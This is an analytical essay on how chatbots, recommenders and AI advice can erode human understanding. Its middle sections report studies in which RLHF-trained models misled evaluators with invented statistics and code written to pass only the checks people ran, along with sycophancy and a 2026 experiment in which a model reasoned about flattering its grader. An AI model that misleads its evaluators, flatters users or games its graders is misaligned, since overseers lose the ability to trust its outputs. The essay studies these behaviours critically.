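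Naboulsi asks whether models fabricate citations because training rewards it, and concludes "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but it did not, and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a list of sources as evidence that a person or program has consulted them. These systems now have ways of checking, but a reader often can't tell from an answer whether the system has used them.

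The claim about accurate answers is harder to accept. Nguyen argues that trusting others' expertise is unavoidable because no one can master every specialty that science draws on. His spouse, a chemist, relies on the statistical software in her instruments without being an expert in statistics. He adds that if experts had to justify everything to laypeople, they would have to either mislead them or do only what laypeople could follow. If accepting a sound answer without evaluating it were itself a harm, a good encyclopedia would harm its readers. However, readers can lose protection against a source that later goes wrong, even before they lose any skill through disuse.

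### Training on approval

A chatbot can become convincing without being right, even if its developers want only correct answers. Developers often train it to earn raters' approval, and raters may approve a wrong answer if they miss the mistake. Training can therefore raise approval either by removing errors or by making them harder to spot. If a question is too hard for the model to answer correctly, making errors harder to spot may be the only way to raise approval.

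Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of post-training that uses a reward model. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

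The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was fitted to human judgments of this task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study tended to write a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, and gave them the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged work from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

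| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. With the task-specific reward, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained models invented authoritative-looking statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote code that was hard to read. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often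 failed the evaluators' first test.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model was right more often, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. They also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

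These results are now mainly of historical interest, both because the models are old and because the training setup was flawed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not check answers against it. Since the model usually could not find the right answer either, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

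Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. But they repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. The short passages can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers put them back into the new setup, accuracy did not fall as the reward went up, though it hardly rose above chance.

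*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry cannot check long documents either. This is a fair defence of the reward model but a weak one of the truncated passages, since a chatbot that never sees the document has no chance to be honest about it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that training on approval can teach persuasion when neither the model nor its judge has access to the truth. That condition might still hold for questions whose answers take years to confirm.

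### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can arise in the same way. People who can't check an answer can still see at once whether it agrees with them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. According to the summary in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), several model families trained on human feedback show sycophancy on questions ranging from plain fact to ethics.

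*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training on human ratings makes chatbots more sycophantic, and a small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good blunt one 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns that preference into a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers then usually train the chatbot to earn more reward, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from its original behaviour. Under this objective, the optimal chatbot's odds of giving the agreeable answer are e^(0.2/β) times the original odds. If it began by giving each answer half the time, it will give the agreeable one 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.05, so a weaker penalty amplifies the raters' slight preference more.

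Chandna and colleagues criticize the 2024 experiment but accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, through training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The distinction seems important because an annotator may have instructions and time to look things up, while a user is rating a reply to their own question and may badly want to be right.

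A model may also learn to please an automated grader. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a leading model in 80 environments they had identified as open to reward hacking. Reasoning aimed at flattering the grader appeared in 27% of episodes, yet the model looked as good as before on many standard alignment tests. The researchers picked environments likely to provoke the behaviour, so 27% is not an estimate for ordinary chatbots. The title of *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a paper on sycophancy among interacting models, suggests that approval training is not necessarily the only cause.

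Sycophantic errors are unusually hard to catch because they occur where the user is already wrong. Suppose someone holds false beliefs about 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and asks a chatbot all 100, of which it gets 10 wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chatbot contradicts about 18 of the 20 false beliefs. About 8 of its errors contradict correct beliefs, which gives the user a reason to check those answers. If all 10 errors instead agree with the user, the chatbot still scores 90% on an accuracy test, but it contradicts only 10 of the false beliefs and confirms the other 10.

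### Counting the errors that get through

If a system makes e errors in 100 answers and users catch a share c of them, then:

Uncaught errors = e(1 − c)

If a system gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and its users catch 75% of them, 5 errors go uncaught. A system that gives only 5 wrong answers in 100 leaves just as many uncaught if its users catch none.

| Errors in 100 answers | Share caught | Number caught | Uncaught |
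|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
| 12 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 2 |

The number of uncaught errors rises only if the drop in errors people catch is larger than the drop in errors the system makes. When the system goes from 20 errors to 12, it makes 8 fewer but users catch 9 fewer, so one more goes uncaught. Once the system makes fewer than 5 errors, it leaves fewer uncaught than the original did, even if users catch none. Growing trust can therefore increase uncaught errors for a while, but not indefinitely if accuracy keeps improving. The risk lasts longest where answers keep getting more convincing after accuracy has stalled. Large persuasion experiments provide evidence about convincingness, but the number of uncaught errors also depends on how often people notice mistakes.

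The same calculation shows how much the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment matters. In the repaired version, wrong answers fell from 51 in 100 to 28. If they had also become as persuasive as in the original study with the general reward, evaluators would have approved 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%. The number of wrong answers approved would still have fallen, from about 24 per 100 answers to about 20.

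The share of errors that users catch can fall even if they read as attentively as before. Suppose that 15 of the 20 original errors are glaring and 5 are subtle, and that users catch only the glaring ones. If engineers remove all the glaring errors, the share caught drops from 75% to zero, but users hold no more false beliefs than before.

Users may also have good reason to stop checking. Suppose that checking an answer takes 5 minutes and catches 75% of errors, and that each uncaught error wastes 50 minutes. When the system makes 20 errors in 100 answers, a user who checks everything spends 500 minutes checking and misses 5 errors, losing 750 minutes in total. A user who checks nothing loses 1,000. When the system makes 12 errors, the user loses 650 minutes by checking everything and 600 by checking nothing, so a sensible user stops. That user loses 150 fewer minutes than with the old system,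 but has 12 false beliefs instead of 5. This reversal in understanding leaves the user better off, whereas the well-meaning platform's feed could make users worse off without misinforming them.

That conclusion depends on the user knowing how much time an error wastes. If people start using the better system for bigger decisions, an uncaught error might waste 150 minutes. With 12 errors, checking nothing now wastes 1,800 minutes, while checking everything takes 950. A user who still thinks of errors as minor will keep skipping the checks and lose far more time than they did with the older system, which made more mistakes.

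If the remaining errors are also harder to see, even a well-informed user may give up checking. Suppose that a 5-minute check now catches only 25% of them. A user who checks everything is left with 9 errors and loses 1,850 minutes in total, slightly more than by checking nothing. Readers would then need a faster or better check, perhaps from an outside tester whose work serves many readers at once, because more diligence would not help.

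Experience can correct misplaced trust if people discover the errors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which people believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, and began to discount the confidence only after experience had shown it to be unreliable. Someone who uses a chatbot to write spreadsheet formulas will probably notice its mistakes, because bad formulas tend to produce totals that don't add up, but someone who asks it why a war began may never notice them.

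## The view that accurate advice depletes shared knowledge

Advice might leave people knowing less even when it is honest, accurate and exactly what they asked for. Such advice lacks the kind of fault that engineers could try to repair in a feed designed to attract clicks or a chatbot that hides its mistakes. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. People who work through their own problems also produce knowledge that others can use. Good advice spares them the work, so they produce less of it. Taking the advice is the right choice for each person, but it leaves the community with less knowledge to draw on.

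In this view, a more powerful system is one that gives people more accurate advice about their own situations. The model comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the authors describe their analysis as purely theoretical. The model is still useful because it makes clear which assumptions the argument needs.

### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

The model separates general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from knowledge of one person's situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds differ from shares and how long she can leave her money invested. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which personal knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, as when a doctor observes every symptom but doesn't understand the disease.

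The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something about the software that other engineers could use. But nearly all the benefit of writing it up goes to strangers. In the model, each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions, so they consider only their own case when choosing how hard to work. Economists call such an unrewarded benefit to others an externality. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the mechanism and argues that markets make the problem worse, because they reward predictions about individuals far better than they reward checking and sharing what everyone needs to know.

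In the formal version, everyone makes two estimates, one of a general fact and one of a fact about their own case. An estimate is correct if it falls within one unit of the truth. Its precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and an estimate of precision p is correct with probability

G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. G climbs steeply and then flattens out. It is 0.68 at a precision of 1, 0.95 at 4 and 0.99 at 7.

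Let X be the precision of public knowledge, which everyone shares, and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. Then:

Y = y₀ + λe + τ

Payoff = A·G(X) + C·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

y₀ is the precision the person starts with, e is effort, λ is how much that effort teaches them about their case, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. A is the value of getting only the general estimate right, and C is the extra value of also getting the estimate for their case right. A and C add up to 1. The last term is the burden of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how quickly that burden rises.

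People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

e^(α−1) = C·λ·G(X)·g(Y)

where g is the slope of G. The right-hand side is the reward for a little more effort. It grows with X, because knowing your own case is more useful when you understand the general matter too. It shrinks as Y grows, because G flattens out. Good advice raises Y directly, so it reduces the reward for effort.

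Public knowledge then changes from one generation to the next:

1/X′ = 1/(X + ke) + D

X′ is the next generation's public precision. Effort adds ke to the stock, where k reflects both how much people learn about the general matter from effort and how many people pool what they learn. D is the amount of change in the world, such as new diseases or financial products, that makes old knowledge less reliable, so X shrinks without continuing effort.

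AI advice affects public knowledge only by changing e. The equations also treat τ as a constant, so the advice stays equally accurate however little the public knows. In a sympathetic critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) interpret an eventual decline in the quality of AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues describe human knowledge as an input to AI, but their baseline equations leave that feedback out. In those equations, the advice loses its value because people no longer have the general knowledge they need to use it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) instead models AI itself getting worse as it trains on AI output.

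### The first generation gains the most

If α = 2, public precision is 4, and y₀, λ and C are all 1 (so A is 0), the effort condition becomes e = 0.954·g(1 + e + τ).

Without AI, effort is e = 0.192, personal precision is 1.192, and people judge their own case correctly with probability 0.725. If the AI offers advice of precision 3, effort falls by 87%, to 0.025, but personal precision rises to 4.025 and the probability of judging one's own case correctly rises to 0.955. The probability of getting both estimates right rises from 0.69 to 0.91. The advice is a large improvement for the people alive at the time, and it also saves them some work.

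If k = 5.2 and D = 0.05, then without AI each generation's effort raises public precision from 4 to 5, and change in the world lowers it back to 4, since 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. With the AI's advice, effort adds only 0.13, so the next generation inherits a precision of 3.4. That generation has slightly less reason to make an effort, and passes on even less. Public precision eventually settles at 1.4, where people judge the general matter correctly 76% of the time instead of 95%.

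The same calculation gives the long-run outcome for other levels of accuracy:

| Precision of advice (τ) | Effort | Public precision (X) | Chance of judging own case correctly | Chance of judging general matter correctly | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.192 | 4.0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.061 | 2.4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

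The payoff peaks when τ is close to 1.5. Going from no advice to τ = 1.5 makes people 16 percentage points more likely to judge their own case correctly and about 8 points less likely to judge the general matter correctly. Raising τ from 3 to 5 adds only 3 points to the first probability and subtracts about 17 from the second. Advice that is already good has little room to improve, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the payoff has a single peak under a mild condition on what people know beforehand. That peak can be at τ = 0, in which case any advice does harm in the long run.

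This is a reversal of the threshold kind, and it is unusually hard to detect. A trial comparing a stronger version with a weaker one would have to run for generations to detect it, because the first generation benefits from every increase in accuracy. Researchers also couldn't detect it by comparing individuals within one community, because everyone there draws on the same public knowledge, whether or not they take the advice.

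General knowledge falls with each increase in the accuracy of advice, including the increases that make people better off. In this example, someone who cares only about what the community understands would choose τ = 0, rather than the τ = 1.5 that someone who cares about good decisions would choose.

### Why pooling helps

Acemoglu and colleagues find that wider sharing of what people learn raises the long-run payoff, however accurate the advice is. In their model, people live on separate "islands" and share general knowledge only with others on the same island. Larger islands, better forums and better search all increase k. In the example with τ = 3, doubling k raises long-run public precision from 1.4 to about 2.05 and the payoff from 0.73 to 0.81.

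In the model, richer general knowledge makes it more worthwhile for people to work on their own cases, so their effort rises slightly too, and the community learns from that effort. With a public good such as a park or a charity, each person often gives less when others give more. That doesn't happen in the model because nobody was contributing to general knowledge on purpose.

But pooling must grow a great deal to keep up with better advice. When pooling is very wide, the best level of accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the community's size. With α = 2, a community ten times as large could tolerate roughly 2.3 more units of precision before the advice started to do harm. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also consider capping the accuracy of the advice.

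The model's result also depends on people pooling honest estimates with independent errors. The average of such estimates gets more accurate as more people contribute, but if many contributors repeated the same mistake, sharing more widely would spread it.

### When shared knowledge disappears

The paper's title refers to a more extreme outcome, in which general knowledge falls to zero. A community at zero would stay there, because personal knowledge is useless alone, so nobody has a reason to make the effort that would add to general knowledge. The important question is whether a community with a little general knowledge recovers or slides back to zero.

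When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people actually make is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). Suppose people are making just enough effort to maintain the stock, and it then falls to 1/4 of its level. The effort needed falls to 1/16. With α = 2, the exponent for actual effort is 1/2, so actual effort falls only to 1/2. This is more than enough, and the stock grows back. With α = 1.2, the exponent is 2.5, so actual effort falls to 1/32. This is half of what is needed, and the stock keeps shrinking.

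The threshold is where the exponent equals 2, at α = 1.25. Below it, the zero-knowledge state is locally stable, meaning that a community close to that state moves toward it.

Acemoglu and colleagues also express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in its reward. In their model, the elasticity is 1/(α − 1), and collapse can be a trap only if it is above 4. This is demanding, because at an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third, and halving the reward reduces it by 94%. In an extension where public learning depends on effort raised to a power β, the elasticity has to exceed 4/β, so the condition is even harder to meet when effort and public learning are less tightly linked. At β = 0.5, the elasticity would have to be above 8.

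If the condition holds, the community has a tipping point. With α = 1.2, and k adjusted so that public precision again stays at 4 without AI, the tipping point is about 0.015, so a community would have to lose almost all its public knowledge before the rest slid to zero. Advice of precision 0.2 raises the tipping point to about 0.13 and lowers the stable level from 4 to about 1.8. At 0.3, the tipping point and the stable level have met and disappeared, and public knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Advice that good would have improved people's chance of judging their own case correctly only from 0.68 to 0.75. Communities near this threshold could get very little warning, because a small improvement in the advice takes them from a substantial stock of knowledge to none.

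If the condition fails, as it does when α = 2, there is no trap, and some general knowledge survives at any finite level of accuracy. The decline in the table still occurs, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run payoff approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect, because people eventually have no reason to learn. A moderate elasticity therefore prevents a sudden collapse, but not erosion. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the centre that published the paper, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of "sticky" learning, where AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

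Kallel and El Louadi object that the argument depends on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure. They expect it to vary widely, since doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, face legal liability, and don't give up their training just because a machine gives good answers. They propose measuring it by tracking public contributions, such as shared documentation, as different firms get AI assistants at different times.

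Such a study would be valuable, but it could easily mislead people about the risk of collapse. Kallel and El Louadi define the elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, whereas the threshold of 4 concerns the response of effort to its reward. In the worked example, effort falls by 87% although its elasticity with respect to reward is only 1, because the advice has removed 87% of the reward. A researcher who saw people nearly stop learning might conclude that they were close to a collapse, when in that example no collapse is possible. To judge the risk, the researcher would also need to know how much the reward had fallen. A researcher could also underestimate the risk if effort has barely changed only because the advice is not yet very good.

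### Experts who keep learning

Everyone in the model lives for one period and responds to the same incentive. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that this leaves out the people who have done most to preserve knowledge. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who attributes the long human lifespan partly to the help that women past childbearing age give to younger relatives. Older specialists likewise teach, correct and preserve knowledge for reasons other than solving their own problems, so an AI that solves those problems gives them no reason to stop.

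The mathematics supports Robbins on total collapse. If these experts add a constant amount to public knowledge each period, a community at zero doesn't stay there. Even a small contribution can sustain a much larger stock, because a small stock takes little effort to maintain. In the example, a whole generation originally added 1 unit of precision. Experts who added only 0.1 would keep public precision at about 1.4 even if nobody else learned anything, and experts who added 0.01 would keep it at about 0.44.

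More accurate advice would still lower the stock toward that level. A bigger difficulty is that experts develop by struggling with cases as trainees. If today's surgical trainees let AI handle those cases, there may be far fewer experienced surgeons to teach in thirty years. Robbins cites research by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level work can interrupt the way experts pass unwritten knowledge to novices. The constant in the equation would then be a delayed effect of earlier effort, and it would eventually shrink too. Robbins's proposal, which would create senior posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who check and correct AI output, partly addresses this. Nobody in the model has a reason to acquire general knowledge for its own sake, and paid posts would provide one.

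### Advice that works without understanding

The assumption that personal knowledge is worthless on its own seems much too strong for many kinds of advice. A patient can take the right tablet without knowing how it works. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves imagine a system that might trade for an investor, who could profit without understanding bonds.

Relaxing the assumption removes the zero-knowledge trap. If people gain something from understanding their own case whatever the state of general knowledge, they always make some effort, and that effort always adds to shared knowledge. Suppose that half of the value comes from personal knowledge alone and the other half from having both kinds. In the long run, nearly perfect advice would then leave people with a payoff of about 0.5 instead of nearly 0. They would get about 0.69 without AI, so very accurate advice still leaves them worse off.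 If all the value came from personal knowledge, better advice would always help.

This objection is more convincing about people's decisions than about their understanding. A patient who takes the right tablet recovers, but a doctor who did not have to work out the diagnosis learns less from the case, and so do the doctor's colleagues. How much that matters depends on whether anyone will later need the general knowledge, for instance to notice wrong advice or to treat a disease that is new to the system.

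### AI that adds to general knowledge

The baseline model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi consider its most vulnerable assumption. Their main counterexample is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. They also point out that AI can increase what the public gets from a given amount of human effort, by helping a programmer turn a quick fix into reusable documentation or a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report. They credit earlier commentators, Cordasco and Galiani, with the objection that fixed categories of knowledge exclude new hybrids of human and machine skill.

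Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this. In one extension, better AI also improves pooling. With α = 2, their conclusion holds as long as pooling ultimately grows by less than about 65% for each extra unit of precision in the advice. In another, AI generates "synthetic data" that adds a fixed amount, τ_syn, to public knowledge each period:

1/X′ = 1/(X + ke + τ_syn) + D

Public knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

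The extension assumes that AI's contribution to general knowledge stays fixed while advice improves. In practice, the same advances may well improve both. In the worked example, advice of precision 3 cuts what people add from 1 unit per generation to 0.13, so AI would have to add about 0.87 to keep public precision at 4. If it added more, general knowledge would grow even though people had almost stopped learning. The extension therefore shows only that progress in personal advice depletes knowledge when nothing else changes, not that progress in AI as a whole does.

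Mathematics is among the most promising fields for such a contribution, because a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues cite theorem-proving systems that use proof assistants, programs that verify each step of a formal argument. In July 2026, Kallel and El Louadi listed mathematics among the fields where AI already produces lasting general knowledge. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the theorem people had in mind. AI proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose remain unverified until competent people have read them, and the number of such readers depends on people continuing to learn mathematics.

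In the model, even a correct proof adds to public knowledge only when it improves what people know, so a library of valid theorems that no mathematician understands would add nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data is less likely to add anything new in medicine or investing, where nobody can check a general claim mechanically. It seems reasonable to expect the depletion to be weakest in fields with quick, objective tests and strongest where a general claim takes years to confirm.

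### Cheap knowledge and missing extremes

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) described a different route to a similar outcome. In Peterson's simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution whose long tails represent rare or eccentric knowledge. In each round, 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample that leaves out the tails, or do nothing. The public's picture of the truth comes from the 100 most recent samples. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes that picture to be the full range of what there is to know.

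With no discount on AI samples, public belief after nine generations was 0.09 from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 20% discount increased the distance to 0.22, and a 50% discount increased it to 0.40. These figures assume that the AI cuts off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is severe. When it cut off only values beyond two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Peterson doesn't claim that real knowledge has this shape, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

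Different kinds of power make AI harmful in the two models. Peterson's AI does harm because it is cheap enough for many people to rely on and because it leaves things out. In his simulation, an AI that represented the full range of knowledge would do little damage, however cheap it was. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the advice leaves nothing out, and the damage grows as it gets more accurate. Making AI more accurate and complete would therefore address Peterson's problem but could worsen theirs. The public in Peterson's model also learns from the AI samples, so pooling more of them can distort what everyone believes, whereas the public in the other model learns only from people.

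They also differ on what happens when general knowledge becomes scarce. In Peterson's simulation, neglected knowledge becomes more valuable to anyone who finds it, so people who notice this in time go back to the original sources. The faster people learned how valuable each source was, the less public belief narrowed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related simulation of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. Rogers' paradox is the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning for themselves. The paradox remained when people could copy from an AI, but disappeared when they could override the AI and learn afresh after a failed copy.

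Acemoglu and colleagues assume the opposite response. As general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn, because no one can profit from supplying the missing knowledge. That fits the engineer who gets nothing for explaining her bug to strangers. It fits textbook authors, consultants and teachers less well, because they can charge more when few others understand a subject. But those experts can limit the decline only if their customers realize that they lack general knowledge, and people who get accurate advice about every personal decision may not realize it.

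## The view that sources change to suit the system

If only a few people use a search engine or feed, other people have little reason to care how it works. Once many people depend on it, anyone who wants customers, readers or a good report has a reason to supply whatever it rewards. Power here means reach, or how many people depend on the system. The worry is that when a system has enough reach, people change the things it describes to fit its descriptions, and whatever it can't read disappears.

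### Forests and windows

The anthropologist James Scott made this argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State*, and summarized it in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. They sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class and counted the trees in sample plots. Their tables left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly all the wildlife.

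Foresters then planted new forests to match the tables, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. Officials knew these forests better than the old ones, partly because the new forests were simpler. For almost a century they gave steady, cheap timber. But they were more vulnerable to disease and storms, and they lacked much of the plant and animal life that builds soil. Once the trees had used up the soil left by the old forest, growth fell steeply. Until then, the officials' records would have shown that the method worked.

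People adapt too. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott reports that their health suffered for more than a century. The state could recover the lost revenue by raising the tax on each opening, so the damage would not have shown up in its accounts.

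Surnames spread roughly as far as officials did. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants in 1427, few Tuscan families had a surname. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside.

### Legible to whom

A label that helps one reader can be useless to another. People in Durham, Connecticut, call one road the Guilford Road because it leads to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other towns also have a Durham Road. These names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher would not know which road they meant. The official name, Route 77, identifies the road for the dispatcher but doesn't show travellers where it goes.

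Officials who reshape a society often come to know it better. In a letter to Cato Unbound (2010), Jacob Levy points out that Scott's planners make the world more knowable and largely succeed in learning what they need to administer it. Whether understanding has fallen therefore depends on whose understanding one measures.

Being hard for the state to read does not always protect people, either. In a reply to Scott, also in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong describes the late Roman landlord Flavius Apion, whose men beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian worried about such private forces but could do little, since Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy. Where the emperor could not see what happened in the countryside, local strongmen could do as they liked.

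### From states to software

*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay from the Belfer Center at Harvard, extends Scott's argument to software. Programmers turn people, songs and restaurants into records that a computer can sort and combine, much as foresters turned woods into tables. Software does this faster and almost everywhere. A Prussian minister could read a timber table, but when one program creates the categories and another acts on them, the person nominally in charge may understand neither program.

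The Belfer essay holds that large-scale abstractions inevitably fail. However, *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that builds on the work of Farrell and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and democracies cannot coordinate large numbers of people without simplification. A price, for example, is useful to a buyer because it leaves out almost everything about how the product was made. The Belfer essay grants that modern systems of rules and records were largely an improvement on what came before. The Knight essay's argument seems right, but it leaves open which details a given simplification discards and who loses as a result.

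The Knight essay's example is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. This helped honest traders, but it also helped the owners of grain elevators, the warehouses that bought from farmers, profit by mixing grain of different quality. Suppose the top grade allows 2% dirt. An owner buys 100 bushels with 1% dirt at the top price and 50 bushels with 4% dirt at a lower price. The mixture contains exactly 2% dirt, so all 150 bushels sell as top grade. Farmers felt the owners were stealing from them but had trouble explaining how such a technical scheme hurt them.

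AI could reduce the pressure to conform. Tax officials needed surnames because they struggled to distinguish people named Giovanni, but a language model can interpret descriptions that fit no standard form. According to the Knight essay, such models are very good at translating between the jargons of different military branches, which currently need a special program to agree on terms. Easy translation may hide real differences in how the branches work, but according to the essay, the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks.

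People who conform only because a system cannot understand them may be able to stop as systems improve, but those who conform to get a better result will still have a reason to. That reason gets stronger as more decisions depend on the system. In China, senior officials have judged provincial administrators by economic growth, and the administrators have learned to manipulate the statistics. If senior officials turn to reports written by a language model, the administrators can shape the documents it summarizes. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

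### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative when people's use of it changes the outcome it is about. Suppose a news app forecasts what share of the public will take an interest in a story, and gives the story prominence in proportion to the forecast. Without the app, 20% would be interested. The prominence adds r times the forecast, where r grows with the app's reach:

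Actual interest = 20% + r × forecast

If r = 0.5 and the app first forecasts 20%, actual interest is 30%. The app learns from this and forecasts 30% for the next story of the same kind, which draws 35%. Forecasts and actual interest keep rising until they settle at 40%, where the forecast is exactly right.

In general, the forecasts settle at 20%/(1 − r), which is 22% for an app with little reach (r = 0.1) and 80% for one with a lot (r = 0.75). They end up perfectly accurate in every case, so a test of accuracy would not reveal how much of the interest the app had created. Its owners could find out only by withholding the prominence from a comparable part of the public. Krueger and colleagues' recommender also gained accuracy by changing its users, but this app can do so without an incentive, just by publishing its forecasts and learning from what follows.

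The public may be better informed if the story is good. But anyone, including a rival editor or a politician, who takes the 40% as a sign of what people already cared about is mistaken.

### How publishers and creators adapt

Some predictions undermine themselves instead, because people copy whatever the system uses as a sign of quality. The Belfer Center essay mentions restaurants named "Thai Food Near Me", after the phrase people search for on maps. Songwriters put catchy choruses near the beginning to do well on Spotify. Some podcasters deliberately mispronounce words because listeners write in to correct them, and the ranking software counts the comments as engagement. The restaurant names are harmless and may even help, but the mispronunciations are more troubling because they reward podcasters for getting something wrong.

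These anecdotes do not establish how common such tricks are or how much audiences lose. Aslett and colleagues' figures for "engineered famine" show how much search results can depend on which publishers use the words a reader searches for, but they do not show that the unreliable sites chose the phrase to rank highly. To measure adaptation, a researcher would have to follow the same publishers through a change in the ranking rules and check whether their pages became more or less accurate.

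A small example shows how reach alone could produce a reversal. Suppose 300 of 1,000 product reviews are by people who tested the product. Of those 300 reviews, 240 include a comparison table, as do 60 of the other 700. A review with a table therefore has an 80% chance of being by someone who tested the product, and a new search engine sends its users to reviews with tables. Publishers notice, and if a share R of readers use the engine, the same share of the publishers without tables add one. Readers who don't use the engine pick a review at random.

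| Readers using the engine (R) | Genuine reviews among the engine's results | Genuine reviews among all those people read |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% |
| 10% | 66% | 34% |
| 35% | 48% | 36% |
| 60% | 38% | 35% |
| 90% | 32% | 31% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

Readers as a whole do best when about 35% of them use the engine. Beyond that, each new user gains less than existing users lose from the worse results. When everyone uses it, every review has a table and the engine is no better than picking at random, even though its software has not changed.

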